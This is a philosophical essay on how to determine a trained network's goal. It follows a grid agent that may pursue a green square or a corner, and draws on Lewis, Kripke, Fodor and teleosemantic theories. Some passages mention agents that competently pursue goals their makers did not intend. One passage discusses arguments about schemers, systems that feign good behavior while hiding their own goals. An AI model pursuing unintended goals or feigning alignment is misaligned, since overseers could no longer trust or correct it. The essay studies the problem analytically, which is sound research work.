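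The length of a definition depends on which words we start with. Let the S-cell be the green cell on grids up to 10 by 10 and the corner cell on larger ones, and let the T-cell be the reverse. SWITCH is then "reach the S-cell", and GREEN is "reach the S-cell on grids up to 10 by 10, and the T-cell on larger ones". To break this symmetry, Lewis needs it to be a fact about the world that green cells have more in common than S-cells do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes the opposing view, that people who rank properties this way mistakenly project their own concerns and purposes onto the world. If that view is right, SWITCH is silly only by human standards.

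Naturalness helps much less in choosing between GREEN and CORNER. Neither goal switches at an arbitrary point. CORNER seems more natural in terms of physics, since position is fairly simple, while surfaces of very different composition can look green. But GREEN seems more natural in terms of the network's input, where green may be a single number that is 1 for one cell and 0 for every other, whereas finding the corner means locating two edges of the grid.

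Lewis's standard is the first one, which doesn't depend on the particular network. It would favor the same goal whether the network steered by color or by position. But if an agent follows the green square all over the grid, the fact that corners are more natural obviously doesn't make the corner its goal. So facts about the network must be able to outweigh any advantage that naturalness gives CORNER. Naturalness could then only break ties, and it would break every tie the same way.

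### Rationality as a further constraint

Robert Williams develops Lewis's approach in more detail in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021). He holds that the correct interpretation of an agent's inner states is the one that makes the agent most rational. In his account, the content of perception comes first and depends on what the perceptual state has the function of responding to. Facts about which beliefs and actions would be justified then fix the contents of beliefs and desires.

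This approach depends heavily on what "rational" means. Chalmers notes in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism* that its most familiar versions appeal to means-end rationality, which is choosing actions that serve one's desires given one's beliefs. Williams adds substantive rationality, which also requires good reasons for the beliefs and desires themselves.

Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, illustrates the difference with Sally, who dodges a rock an enemy throws at her. We would say she believes the rock is coming toward her and wants it to miss. A perverse interpreter could say she believes it is flying away, wants it to hit her, and thinks moving aside will magically bring it back. This interpretation makes her action a sensible means to her end, but she has no reason to believe or want any of this. The ordinary interpretation makes her more rational,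 so on Williams's view it is correct.

Williams can also explain why naturalness matters. In *Reply to Critics* (2021), he argues that bizarre properties are unsuitable for genuine explanations, so interpreting Sally as using them to make sense of what she sees makes her out to be a worse reasoner.

Substantive rationality counts against saying the grid agent believes the green square is in the top right when its input shows the square elsewhere. It is unclear whether substantive rationality counts for or against any goal. Pautz observes that Williams says less about reasons for desires than about reasons for beliefs, and suggests that pleasure and pain might provide reasons for desires. Sally has a reason to want the rock to miss because being hit would hurt. Nobody has shown that the grid network feels anything. The nearest thing to pleasure in its training was the reward, which it always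 received on reaching a cell that was both green and in the corner.

Williams built his account for human beings, and says that an alien psychology would require a specification of alien rationality, which "we don't have ready to hand". His original account also raises a difficulty about neural networks, because it requires a separate inner state for each belief. Pautz objected that someone with ordinary conscious experiences might have beliefs even if her brain worked as a holistic network with no such separate states. Williams found this plausible and conceded that his account needed reworking to allow for it.

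### Logging a network's thoughts

Lewis's problem was hypothetical because nobody has all the physical facts about a person. Chalmers points out that engineers can have nearly all the computational facts about an AI system, so interpreting it becomes "more of a real-life task". This task, which he calls propositional interpretability, is to find out which propositions a system represents and whether it believes them, wants them to be true, or has some other attitude toward them. A list of active concepts would not be enough. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system could be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not.

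Chalmers proposes thought logging as a concrete challenge. A thought-logging program would take a full description of an AI system's computations, along with any relevant facts about its surroundings, and produce a running list of the system's attitudes. In his example, the log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgment with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. Since a system might have infinitely many attitudes, the program could record just the active or important ones.

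The grid agent's log might list its goal as reaching the green square, then record a judgment that the square is at (10, 10) and a move to the right. An equally tidy log could list the goal as reaching the top-right corner. The program needs a theory of content to choose between them, meaning an account of what makes an inner state a belief or desire about one thing and not another. Chalmers thinks a complete theory of this kind, together with complete facts about a system, ought to determine the system's attitudes. He adds that nobody has anything close to one, and that it is not obvious one is possible.

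Most existing theories of representation appeal to information, use, or both. According to an information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions. According to a use principle, it represents whatever it directs later processing and behavior toward. Chalmers thinks information works well for perception and use works better for abstract concepts, but he says use theories "often leave many indeterminacies".

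One of his use principles shows how this can happen. Roughly, a system desires something when it acts in a way that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. This principle doesn't determine which goal the grid agent has until something else settles what the agent believes about the green square. A theorist could appeal to the network's history instead, but the green square was in the corner throughout that history.

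Current methods of looking inside networks are also better suited to beliefs than to goals. One of them uses a probe, a small program trained to read some fact off a network's activations. Chalmers describes probes that recovered the positions of the pieces from a network trained to play the board game Othello. When researchers altered the activations to correspond to a different board, the network's moves changed to suit it. To train these probes, the researchers had to know where the pieces really were. A probe for goals would need examples labeled with the network's real goals, which are what the researchers are trying to find out. (Sparse dictionaries do not need such labels, but two of them can break down the same network's activations differently.)

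What a state represents may also depend on its surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where another liquid replaces water, and argued that "water" there refers to that liquid. Similarly, if an engineer connected the grid network to a camera above a warehouse floor with one green tile, its goal might then concern the tile. Chalmers says that an interpreter can add facts about the environment to the data, or stick to narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states. Lewis also confined his interpretation to belief "in the head". An interpreter could also replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here". None of these choices settles whether the goal is GREEN or CORNER, because each goal has a version about the simulated grid, a version about the floor, and a narrow version.

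### Access without behavioral tests

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (draft, May 2026), Friedman and Duede doubt that internal access is the right place to start. Some researchers look for an inner state with the typical features of a belief, desire or intention and, if they find one, conclude that the network has that attitude. Friedman and Duede argue that this method cannot rule out rival explanations unless researchers also observe the system in many different circumstances.

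Their clearest example is a lawyer who, for the purposes of a trial, accepts that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance can guide action much as belief does, but it varies with what is practically at stake. If a probe finds a state correlated with truth, the correlation does not show whether that state is belief or acceptance. Desires raise a similar problem. On one account that Friedman and Duede discuss, a system that desires something tends to attend to reasons for having it, and information about it tends to capture the system's attention. To see whether a network has these tendencies, researchers might have to offer it choices and change its environment. Friedman and Duede conclude that even perfect internal access "may not be necessary or sufficient" for assessing whether language models have desires.

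This is good advice for researchers, who usually examine a few components on a limited set of inputs, but it is not an objection to Lewis, because P already includes what Karl would do in other circumstances.

Behavioral tests do not remove the need for a theory of content either. Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. But CORNER could be false and still pass a test that looks severe, such as moving the green square to the bottom left. An agent that wanted the green square but was wrong about where it was would behave as CORNER predicts.

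Suppose the engineer looks inside an agent that has passed it. She finds a component that holds the coordinates (10, 10), and when she overwrites them with (4, 7), the agent goes there. She checks every grid the network can process and finds that the size of the grid never affects which corner or square the agent heads for. With full access, she now knows where the agent will go and which activations send it there, but not whether those coordinates are a false belief about the green square or a record of where the agent wants to be. In training they matched the positions of the green square and the corner equally well, and they direct the agent to the same cell on either reading.

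The engineer may also find a second component whose activations change reliably with the position of the green square and affect the agent's moves in another way, perhaps by making it step around the square when it is in the path. Charity then favors CORNER, because an agent with the goal GREEN would have to act on two contradictory beliefs about where the square is. She could find the second component by inspecting the network, but she would need Lewis's principle to count the contradiction against GREEN. If she finds no such component, attributing the mistake to the agent violates charity much less, and she must again weigh one compromise against another.

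## Kripke's argument applied to a network's goal

Lewis's interpreter could use every physical fact about Karl. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagines a skeptic who also lets his opponent use every fact about her own mind, and still claims that nothing settles what she means by a word. Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke" rather than as his own.

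### Plus and quus

A woman works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. Suppose that every number she has added before was smaller than 57. (The exact figure doesn't matter, since there are always numbers larger than any she has dealt with.) The skeptic tells her that she should have answered 5. He has no quarrel with her arithmetic. He suggests that by "+" she has always meant a different function, called quus:

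x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Plus and quus give the same result for every sum she has ever done. If she meant quus all along and wants to keep using "+" as she always has, she ought to say 5.

Kripke agrees that this suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, there must be some fact about the woman that makes it false, and the skeptic asks her to produce it. The fact has to make it true that she meant plus and not quus. It also has to show why 125 is what she ought to answer, and not merely what she feels like answering. The skeptic rejects every candidate she offers and concludes that there was no fact about what she meant. Since he could argue in the same way tomorrow about what she means today, there is no fact about that either. (Kripke found this conclusion intolerable and proposed, on Wittgenstein's behalf, to explain talk of meaning by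 a community's agreement in its answers.)

On a 12 by 12 grid with the green square in the bottom left, GREEN and SWITCH specify different target cells for the grid network. The skeptic asks what makes GREEN, rather than SWITCH, the network's goal. The engineer's answer must also determine which cell would count as success on this grid, even if the agent goes to the other one.

A goal involves an "ought" only in the sense that there must be a difference between achieving it and missing it. The network has no duty to reach the green square. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning is normative in some stronger sense, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accept the weaker requirement that a word's meaning must determine which of its uses are correct.

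### Why this is not the problem of induction

The argument resembles David Hume's problem of induction, which is about what entitles us to expect the future to be like the past. An engineer who has watched the agent reach the green square a thousand times faces Hume's problem when she predicts the next run. In Hume's problem, though, there is a fact about what the agent will do next, and she can learn it by waiting.

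Nelson Goodman made Hume's problem harder by inventing the word "grue", which describes something that is green before a certain time and blue afterward. Until that time, all the emeralds we have examined are grue as well as green, so we need a reason to predict that they will stay green. The engineer has the same problem. "The agent always goes to the green square" and "the agent goes to the green square on grids up to 10 by 10 and to the corner on larger ones" fit the training runs equally well, so she needs a reason to base her predictions on one rather than the other.

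SWITCH is modeled on grue, but Goodman assumed he knew what "green" and "grue" meant, and asked which of them to use in predictions. Kripke's skeptic asks what makes it true that a person who says "green" means green and not grue. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the skeptic grants the speaker a perfect memory and faultless arithmetic, because if the skeptic is right, there was never anything definite to remember. Running the agent on the larger grids would answer Goodman's question about it, but the skeptic could still ask whether a run to the corner was a success or a mistake.

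### Instructions, simplicity and a primitive state

The woman can't tell from her past sums which function she meant, because they fit both. For the same reason, the engineer can't tell from the training runs which goal the network has.

She might say that she learned a method. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles, counts out y more, puts the heaps together and counts them all. The skeptic replies that perhaps by "count" she meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case the answer is 5. If she explains "count" by some further rule, he can reinterpret the words of that rule too. *Kripkenstein*, a set of teaching notes, adds that many people mean addition by "+" but can't state a method for it.

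Unlike the grid network, language models are given instructions. Suppose an engineer tells one to go to the green square. She knows what she meant, but the phrase might mean something else to the model, which might apply "the green square" to the corner once the grid is large enough. She could add that she means the green one on grids of every size. This may well change what the model does, and in practice she should try it, but the skeptic will then ask the same question about what the model means by "every size".

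One reply to the skeptic is that she meant plus because plus is the simpler hypothesis. Kripke answered that simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses only if there is a fact for them to be about, which the skeptic denies. Lewis would reply that naturalness is part of what makes it a fact that she meant plus. Crispin Wright objects to such proposals on the grounds that people know what they mean without inferring it from which hypothesis is simplest. That is a fair point about people, but it doesn't apply to the grid network, which is not assumed to know its own goal. In this respect, simplicity is a better candidate for what fixes a network's goal than for what fixes a person's meaning.

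Simplicity still can't settle the case the engineer cares about, in which the agent follows the green square on grids up to 10 by 10 and runs to the corner on larger ones. Any interpretation has to include the change at that size, either in the goal or in the agent's beliefs, and neither option is clearly simpler.

As a last resort, the woman could say that meaning plus is a basic state that does not consist in anything else. Kripke conceded that this might be irrefutable but called it "desperate". The state would have to fit into a finite mind yet cover every possible sum, and she would have to know directly that she was in it. For a network, this proposal is even less attractive. A basic goal would be a further fact on top of the weights, the training and the surroundings. If it could vary while these stayed the same, two copies of the network on identical computers in identical surroundings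 might have different goals, and nobody could find out. If it could not vary, the skeptic would ask how the other facts determine the goal.

### Dispositions

The most popular reply to the skeptic appeals to dispositions. A glass that is never dropped is still fragile, because it would break if dropped. Similarly, the woman had never added 68 and 57 until today, but it was already true yesterday that she would have answered 125. On a dispositional theory, her meaning plus consisted in being disposed to answer that way. A network seems ideal for this theory, since its weights fix what it would do on every grid it can take as input.

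Kripke objected that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that the woman would die before she finished reading them. Her dispositions therefore fit plus and a function that agrees with plus on all the numbers she could ever add, but gives 5 for the rest, equally well. Kripke pointed out that we can't settle the matter by saying she would give the sum if she had a longer life and a bigger brain, because we have no idea what she would do with a brain full of extra matter. She might go insane. And if we say that she would give the sum provided she could carry out her intentions, we have assumed what we were trying to explain.

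Simon Blackburn defended the dispositional account of meaning by observing that a glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although no glass will ever get there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could break there without changing, while a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add sufficiently large numbers. A person with such a brain could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but this hardly shows that she has the ability to be world champion as she is now.

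Suppose the largest grid the network can take in is 100 by 100. A variant of SWITCH that changes over beyond that size fits everything the network would ever do. To test it, the engineer would have to build a larger network, and what that network did would depend on the weights she added. (Some networks apply the same few weights around every cell, so they can take any grid that fits in memory. Blackburn's comparison works better for those, because the engineer would only have to add memory.) But this objection matters much less for goals than for addition. A function with no value for very large numbers is not addition, whereas the engineer loses nothing she needs by saying that the network's goal is GREEN on grids up to 100 by 100 and leaving larger grids open.

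Kripke's other objection is that people are disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman called Smith who always forgets to carry, so she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But if she means whatever function fits her answers, then she means addition without carrying, and she is right every time. We can't exclude her mistakes, because we would already have to know what she means to identify them. Kripke thought that nearly all the trouble with dispositions arises because they determine what people will say, not what they should say.

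This objection matters a great deal for networks because the simple dispositional theory implies that every network pursues its goal perfectly, whatever it does. If the agent runs to the corner on every grid larger than 10 by 10, for example, the theory implies that its goal is SWITCH and that it pursues SWITCH flawlessly.

### Machines that break down

The woman could also compare herself to an adding machine. Kripke argued that this doesn't help, whether "machine" means a program or a physical device. A program on paper consists of more symbols, which the skeptic can read in a quus-like way. A physical device gives only finitely many answers before it wears out, and some of those may be wrong because a wire melts or a gear slips. Saying that it adds except when it malfunctions doesn't solve the problem, because what counts as a malfunction depends on what the designer intended. If the designer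 wanted the gear to slip at a certain point, the slip is part of the machine's proper working. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, notes that relative to a strange enough program, a gear that doesn't stick could be the malfunction.

Kripke developed the point in a 1984 lecture, speaking for himself. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) explains it with a function called nultiplication, which gives the product of two numbers below some enormous limit and zero otherwise. No physical fact about a calculator makes it a multiplier that will eventually break down rather than a nultiplier. Malfunctioning is not a physical property, because a device can malfunction only as an implementation of a particular program. We overlook this because we know who builds calculators and what for, but we would have no such knowledge to judge by if a device fell from the sky. Kripke thought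 the brain was in the same position, at least for anyone who doubts that a god designed it and told us his intentions.

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that a small addition to the standard account of computing escapes the argument without circularity. His example was a wire that carries pulses. If three pulses go in, three come out, so the wire computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it is given. By his definition, a device computes a function if we can pair its input states with the function's arguments and its output states with the function's values, so that the laws of physics guarantee the right output in suitable circumstances, provided the device operates normally for long enough.

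Suppose, however, that the wire sends nothing when more than 10 pulses go in. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, imagines people on another planet whose standard function is "quidentity", which matches identity up to the wire's limit and gives 0 beyond it. They would call the wire an excellent quidentity device, and he argues that no physical fact shows they are wrong. Jeff Buechner, who set out Kripke's lectures in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011), objects that Stabler's definition begs the question. If the wire is a quidentity device, sending nothing for 11 pulses is its normal operation.

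### Weights that nobody chose

The grid network is unusual because it has designers at one level and none at another. People designed the chip it runs on and wrote the code that multiplies activations by weights. If a stray particle flips a bit and the agent steps left when it should have stepped right, that is a breakdown by their standard. Stabler's definition works well here, because "normal operation" can mean that the chip carries out the arithmetic the weights specify, and an engineer can check this without any opinion about the network's goal. For practical purposes, then, we can determine which function from grids to moves the network computes.

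We can know the function a network computes without knowing its goal. When the agent runs to the corner on a 12 by 12 grid, no bit has flipped, and the chip has done exactly what the weights specify. One interpreter may say that the goal is SWITCH, and another that it is GREEN but the agent makes a mistake on large grids. Both agree about the function. To call the run a mistake, we need a standard that the weights themselves could fail to meet. But nobody chose the weights, which makes them a lot like Kripke's device from the sky. The training program adjusted them, and the engineer probably couldn't say what any one of them is for.

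She did choose the reward, though, and on Kripke's account of machines we might let her intention supply the standard. She built the network to reach green squares, so running to the corner would be a malfunction. Her intention does settle what the network is for, but it can't also settle what the network's goal is. If it did, every departure from her intention would be a malfunction, and the network could never have a goal that she did not intend. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, which ignored the cheese and ran to the upper right corner, would have had the goal of reaching the cheese and been very bad at it. Misaligned goals would then be impossible by definition, yet people worry about systems that competently pursue something their makers did not want.

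Users might set the standard instead. In *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, Buechner (2018) extends Kripke's argument to computers in general and asks which user would get to make the necessary stipulations, but leaves the question open. A user's intention has the same defect as a designer's, because it settles only what someone wants from the network.

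### What the skeptic may demand

Some philosophers reply that the skeptic asks for too much. Scott Soames argued in 1997 that the skeptic shifts between two senses of "determine". In the first sense, the facts about the woman's behavior and brain determine that she means plus if they make it impossible for her to mean anything else. In the second, they determine it if someone who knew them all could deduce it by reasoning alone. The skeptic gives us some reason to doubt that anyone could make the deduction, but it does not follow that a person exactly like her in every other respect could mean quus.

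Boghossian objected that the skeptic simply assumes that facts about meaning must be built out of facts of some other kind. To rule out basic facts about meaning, Kripke would have had to show that they are inherently suspect, and his calling the idea desperate does not show that. But Boghossian later argued that because dispositions are finite, meanings can be determinate only if they do not depend entirely on other facts. Soames's reply avoids this commitment, because he can say that the other facts settle what a speaker means even though nobody can see how.

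Both replies are strong when applied to a person adding numbers, because we are already sure she means plus. Like Lewis's credo, they are much weaker when applied to the grid network. Soames gives the engineer a good reason not to conclude that there is no fact about the network's goal just because she can't derive one from the weights, but he gives her no reason to think there is one.

Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) answers the skeptic's demand directly by improving the dispositional theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his proposal is roughly that someone means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing, such as alcohol, exhaustion or inhaled chemicals, is interfering with her general thinking. Her disposition is stable if the proportion of wrong answers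 tends toward zero as she answers more questions. These conditions don't mention what she means, so the proposal seems to avoid Kripke's charge of circularity.

The encyclopedia objects that she might mean some quus-like function and be answering wrongly whenever she gives the sum. It argues that Warren could exclude this only by writing into his definition of "normal" that she means addition. This seems unfair to him. On his theory, to mean addition is to have the disposition, so he doesn't need to exclude the possibility that a clearheaded woman has it and means something else.

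Warren's theory has more trouble with networks. Suppose the engineer always puts the green square away from the corner, and the agent follows it only on grids up to 10 by 10. If she draws grid sizes evenly from 5 to 10, the agent always reaches the green square. If she draws them evenly from 5 to 20, 10 of the 16 sizes are too large, and its failure rate settles at 62.5 percent. Measured against SWITCH, it never fails in either case. So if larger grids count as normal situations, Warren's theory implies that the agent's goal is SWITCH, and if they don't, GREEN and SWITCH tie with no failures.

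Occasional errors cause a different difficulty. If a network misses the green square on 3 percent of grids, scattered over every size, its error rate will settle at 3 percent however many grids the engineer tries, because its weights are fixed. The rate never approaches zero, so by Warren's standard the network does not have GREEN as its goal unless those grids are abnormal. With people, we can list the things that interfere with thinking without mentioning addition, because drink and exhaustion impair so much else. Nothing comparable need be wrong with the network on those grids. The chip is working, the input is clear, and the grids may have nothing in common except that the agent misses the green square.

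## The disjunction problem for learned goals

A theory of goals has to allow an agent to fail at its own goal, and the simple dispositional theory does not. Jerry Fodor found the same problem in causal theories, using the example of a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Most such things near a pond are flies, so the frog gets fed, but it also snaps at a passing BB pellet. It may have mistaken the pellet for a fly, or it may have been after small, dark, moving things all along, in which case it made no mistake.

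According to the crude causal theory of content, inner states of type R represent Cs if and only if Cs cause Rs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. Because the paper caused her "cat" state, the theory implies that the state represents crumpled paper as well as cats, and that she has made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to anything else that might have fooled her, so according to the theory she could never mistake anything for a cat. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory gives her state the content "cat or crumpled paper" when it should be "cat".

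### Green, corner or either

The grid network also has a disjunctive candidate goal, GREEN-OR-CORNER, which is to reach the green square or the top-right corner, whichever is nearer. The square and the corner were the same cell in training.

If the green square is at (1, 1), an agent in cell (3, 4) is 5 moves from the square and 13 from the corner, while an agent in (8, 9) is 15 moves from the square and 3 from the corner. An agent with the goal GREEN-OR-CORNER goes to the square from (3, 4) and to the corner from (8, 9). If the agent behaves like this, the engineer may want to say that its goal is GREEN and that it goes wrong when it starts near the corner. She can't say so if an agent aims at whatever it steers toward, because the corner is then part of its goal. On that view, if the agent once got stuck in cell (5, 5), that cell would be part of its goal as well.

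Suppose the engineer looks inside several trained networks and finds in each a component that marks one cell of the grid, and the agent heads for that cell. In one network, the color inputs determine which cell is marked. In another, the edges of the grid determine it. We can call their agents the color agent and the position agent. The engineer wrote GREEN into the reward program for both, and both score perfectly on the training grids. A theory of content should specify what the mark is about in each network.

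### What the mark indicated in training

Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state represents what it indicated during learning. In his sense, a state indicates something if the state's occurrence guarantees that thing under the right background conditions. Suppose a teacher trains a child's "dog" state on real dogs in good light. If a fox triggers the state after the lessons end, the child has made a mistake on this account.

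Fodor objected that no principled line separates learning from having learned. That is a fair point about children, but a network's training ends at its last weight adjustment. His other objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* also reports, is harder to avoid. If a child learning "dog" had met a fox just before her lessons ended, the fox would have triggered the same state as the dogs did, so we might as well say that she learned "dog or fox". We could appeal to what the teacher meant her to learn, but that would explain one mind's contents by another's.

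Throughout the grid network's training, the marked cell was certain to be both green and in the corner, so Dretske's theory does not determine whether the goal's content is GREEN, CORNER or GREEN-OR-CORNER. If we also counted what the agent would have done had the engineer moved the square on the last training run, we could distinguish the color agent from the position agent, but we would also be counting everything that would have fooled either of them, and so we would be back to the crude theory.

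Dretske faced a similar problem with ocean bacteria that carry tiny magnets. The magnets pull them toward magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them will lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a mistake, unless the magnets were only supposed to indicate magnetic north. In 1986 Dretske answered that a creature has determinate contents only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, so that no fixed list of cues could be what it represents. Barry Loewer pointed out that learning ends at death, so the list is then complete. The list is also complete for a network with fixed weights, even though the network continues to act.

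A theory of content can easily allow for error if it requires a link weaker than certainty between a belief and what it is about. In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche consider a theory that requires only a positive correlation, and they identify circumstances in which natural selection favors a belief that X over a belief that X or Y. But the training grids don't provide such circumstances, because the mark correlates exactly as well with green as with the corner.

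### Which connection depends on which

Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, does not appeal to history. He proposed that a state represents the cause on which its other causes depend, provided that this cause does not depend on them. For example, foxes trigger a person's "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but dogs could still trigger it if foxes did not.

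The theory gives sensible answers for both agents. If we cut the connection between color and the color agent's mark, the corner no longer gets a mark, even when the green square is there. But the square still gets a mark when we move it out of the corner. The mark is therefore about green, and by the same reasoning the position agent's mark is about the corner.

Asymmetric dependence also offers a way to distinguish an agent whose goal is SWITCH from one whose goal is GREEN but that makes mistakes. Suppose an agent follows the green square on grids up to 10 by 10 and runs to the corner on larger ones. If the agent marks the corner because its green-detecting component misfires there, disabling that component will stop both behaviors, while repairing the misfire will leave the agent following green. The response to the corner then depends on the response to green, but not the reverse, so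 the agent is making a mistake. If a separate component marks the corner on large grids, neither response depends on the other, and SWITCH fits better.

The theory does not settle what a state is about when the dependence runs both ways. The encyclopedia's example is from the time when nobody could tell jadeite from nephrite. Whatever stopped one mineral from triggering a person's "jade" state would have stopped the other too, so the state could not be about either. The same problem arises when a mark appears only on a cell that is both green and in the corner.

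A worse problem concerns the network's input. Light from a dog reaches the eye in countless patterns, but critics of Fodor imagined, unrealistically by their own admission, that dogs always produced a single pattern. In that case the state would be about the pattern instead of the dog, because changing how dogs look would break the state's connection with dogs but not with the pattern. The grid network actually works this way if its input records green as a single number for each cell. The engineer could change the code for green, and the old number would still produce a mark. By Fodor's conditions, the color agent's mark is therefore about a number in its input rather than a green square.

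Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa added that a microelectrode could trigger a "dog" state even if dogs did not, so the required dependence would rarely hold. Doing this to a person takes surgery, but an engineer can set any activation in a network directly.

### What the mark is for

Teleological theories of content appeal to functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so pumping is its function. A heart that fails to pump still has that function. Teleological theories explain misrepresentation as this sort of failure, whereas the crude theory did not allow for error.

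Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the training of language models is close enough to natural selection to meet the conditions of such theories. If so, language models can have representations, but Goldstein and Levinstein leave open exactly what in the world the models represent. On the grid, every weight adjustment that made the agent better at reaching the green square made it better at reaching the corner by exactly the same amount.

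Ruth Millikan determines a representation's content by asking what had to be true for its consumer, the system that uses it, to succeed in the past. The frog's prey-catching system helped frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, so on her view the frog's state means that there is frog food there. On the grid, the consumer is whatever turns the mark into moves. The reward program checks color, so those moves earned reward only because the marked cell was green. On Millikan's theory, the content is therefore GREEN for both the position agent and the color agent.

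David Papineau's theory applies directly to desires, so it suits a question about goals. He holds that a desire is for whichever of its effects led past selection to favor it. On this theory too, both agents have the goal GREEN.

But the position agent will run past a green square to reach an empty corner. Paul Pietroski raised this kind of objection with an invented species, the kimu. A mutation lets them see red and enjoy it, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise or some red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, their state means that there are fewer snorf this way, as she later agreed. But Pietroski argued that the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if you planted a red flag among them. Similarly, people may want sex without wanting babies, even if selection favored that desire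 because it led to babies.

These theories therefore have the same defect as an appeal to the engineer's intention, because both imply that the agent trained by Langosco and colleagues wanted the cheese it ignored.

Karen Neander's theory bases content on what the representing system was selected for responding to. The frog's visual system was selected for responding to small, dark, moving things. It could not have been selected for responding to nutrition, because it has never been sensitive to it. The frog's state therefore represents something small, dark and moving. The frog can still make mistakes, for example when brain damage makes it snap at its own limbs. The theory assigns the content "green" to the color agent and "corner" to the position agent, as most people would.

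However, Neander meant her theory for perception, and an agent need not want what it perceives. A thirsty hiker who heads for a line of trees is responding to the trees but wants water. Similarly, the position agent might use the corner as a sign of where green is. We also cannot extend the theory to goals by asking what normally causes them. Millikan remarked that no tomorrow has ever caused a thought about tomorrow. Similarly, an agent's arrival at a cell comes too late to cause its goal of getting there.

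Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that a state's content explains the system's success. Roughly, the state must carry information that helps the system produce some outcome, and learning or selection must have made that outcome a stable one. Whether we take the outcome to be reaching the green square or reaching the corner, we can explain the position agent's success in training, because its mark was reliably on both. The agent brought about both outcomes from every starting cell, and training stabilized them together. We could count only the outcome that triggered the reward, but that gives Millikan's answer again and faces the same objection.

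### Fodor against Darwin

Fodor eventually decided that the trouble lay in natural selection itself. A process can select frogs that catch flies without selecting them *for* catching flies, since the same frogs also catch black dots. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor argues that only a mind with a purpose or a law about which traits win could make it true that selection was for one and not the other. Someone who breeds zinnias to sell, for example, selects them for their price and not for their roots, even if the zinnias with the best roots always sell for the most. But nature has no mind, and Fodor thought there were no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on everything around it. Being green, for instance, helps an animal on a green background. He concluded that natural selection cannot explain why creatures have the traits they do.

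The usual reply is that "selection for" is about causes. Hearts were selected for pumping because pumping, not thumping, helped animals survive, whether or not anyone observed it. Fodor himself discusses Elliott Sober's example of a sieve with round holes. He grants that it sorts by shape, even when all the round pebbles happen to be red, because of how it works. A reward program is similar, since its code checks color and would have rewarded arrival at a green square anywhere on the grid. The engineer also has a purpose, as Granny does. Training can therefore select for reaching green even if Fodor was right about natural selection. But training does not make the position agent aim at green, just as Granny's purpose does not make her zinnias aim at a high price.

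Alex Rosenberg drew the opposite conclusion from Fodor's argument. He replied in 2013 that if selection can't supply precise contents, then neither frogs nor people have them. Selection only weeds out what does badly, so it doesn't distinguish flies from black dots where the two occur together.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply this reply to neural networks to argue against the fear that training will produce schemers, systems that feign good behavior while pursuing goals of their own. They think Fodor wrongly assumed that a creature has a perfectly determinate inner goal that selection has to get right. In their view, representations are always fuzzy because people abstract them from regularities in behavior, so training only has to produce systems that behave well in every situation they are likely to meet.

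Belrose and Pope are right that nobody should reject natural selection to preserve determinate content for frogs' mental states. But one can keep both by denying that selection fixes content. Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory, whatever its faults, tried to fix it another way. Treating goal content as fuzzy also does little to close the gap between GREEN and CORNER. It may well be indeterminate whether an agent wants the green square or the square whose input number is 1, but where the position agent goes when the engineer moves the square is determinate. Just as the kimu were safe until somebody planted a flag, the agent behaves well until the engineer moves the square, and Belrose and Pope's standard of good behavior covers that case only if she was likely to move it.

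### Content for machines

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, are more hopeful about determinate content. They defend externalism, the view that what a state means depends partly on things outside the system, such as its causal history. But they argue that existing externalist theories are modeled too closely on human beings. In Kripke's account of names, for example, someone fixes a name to a thing, and later speakers use the name intending to keep its reference. A network has no such intentions. Cappelen and Dever propose to remove the details specific to humans and keep the general pattern, in which a system's history anchors its states to things in the world.

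Their main example is SmartCredit, a fictional network that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550. Nothing in the network's arithmetic obviously concerns credit. But programmers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases, and with other training data the same initial network might have learned to sort people by their politics. That history makes it plausible that 550 is about Lucie's credit and not about something that merely correlated with it.

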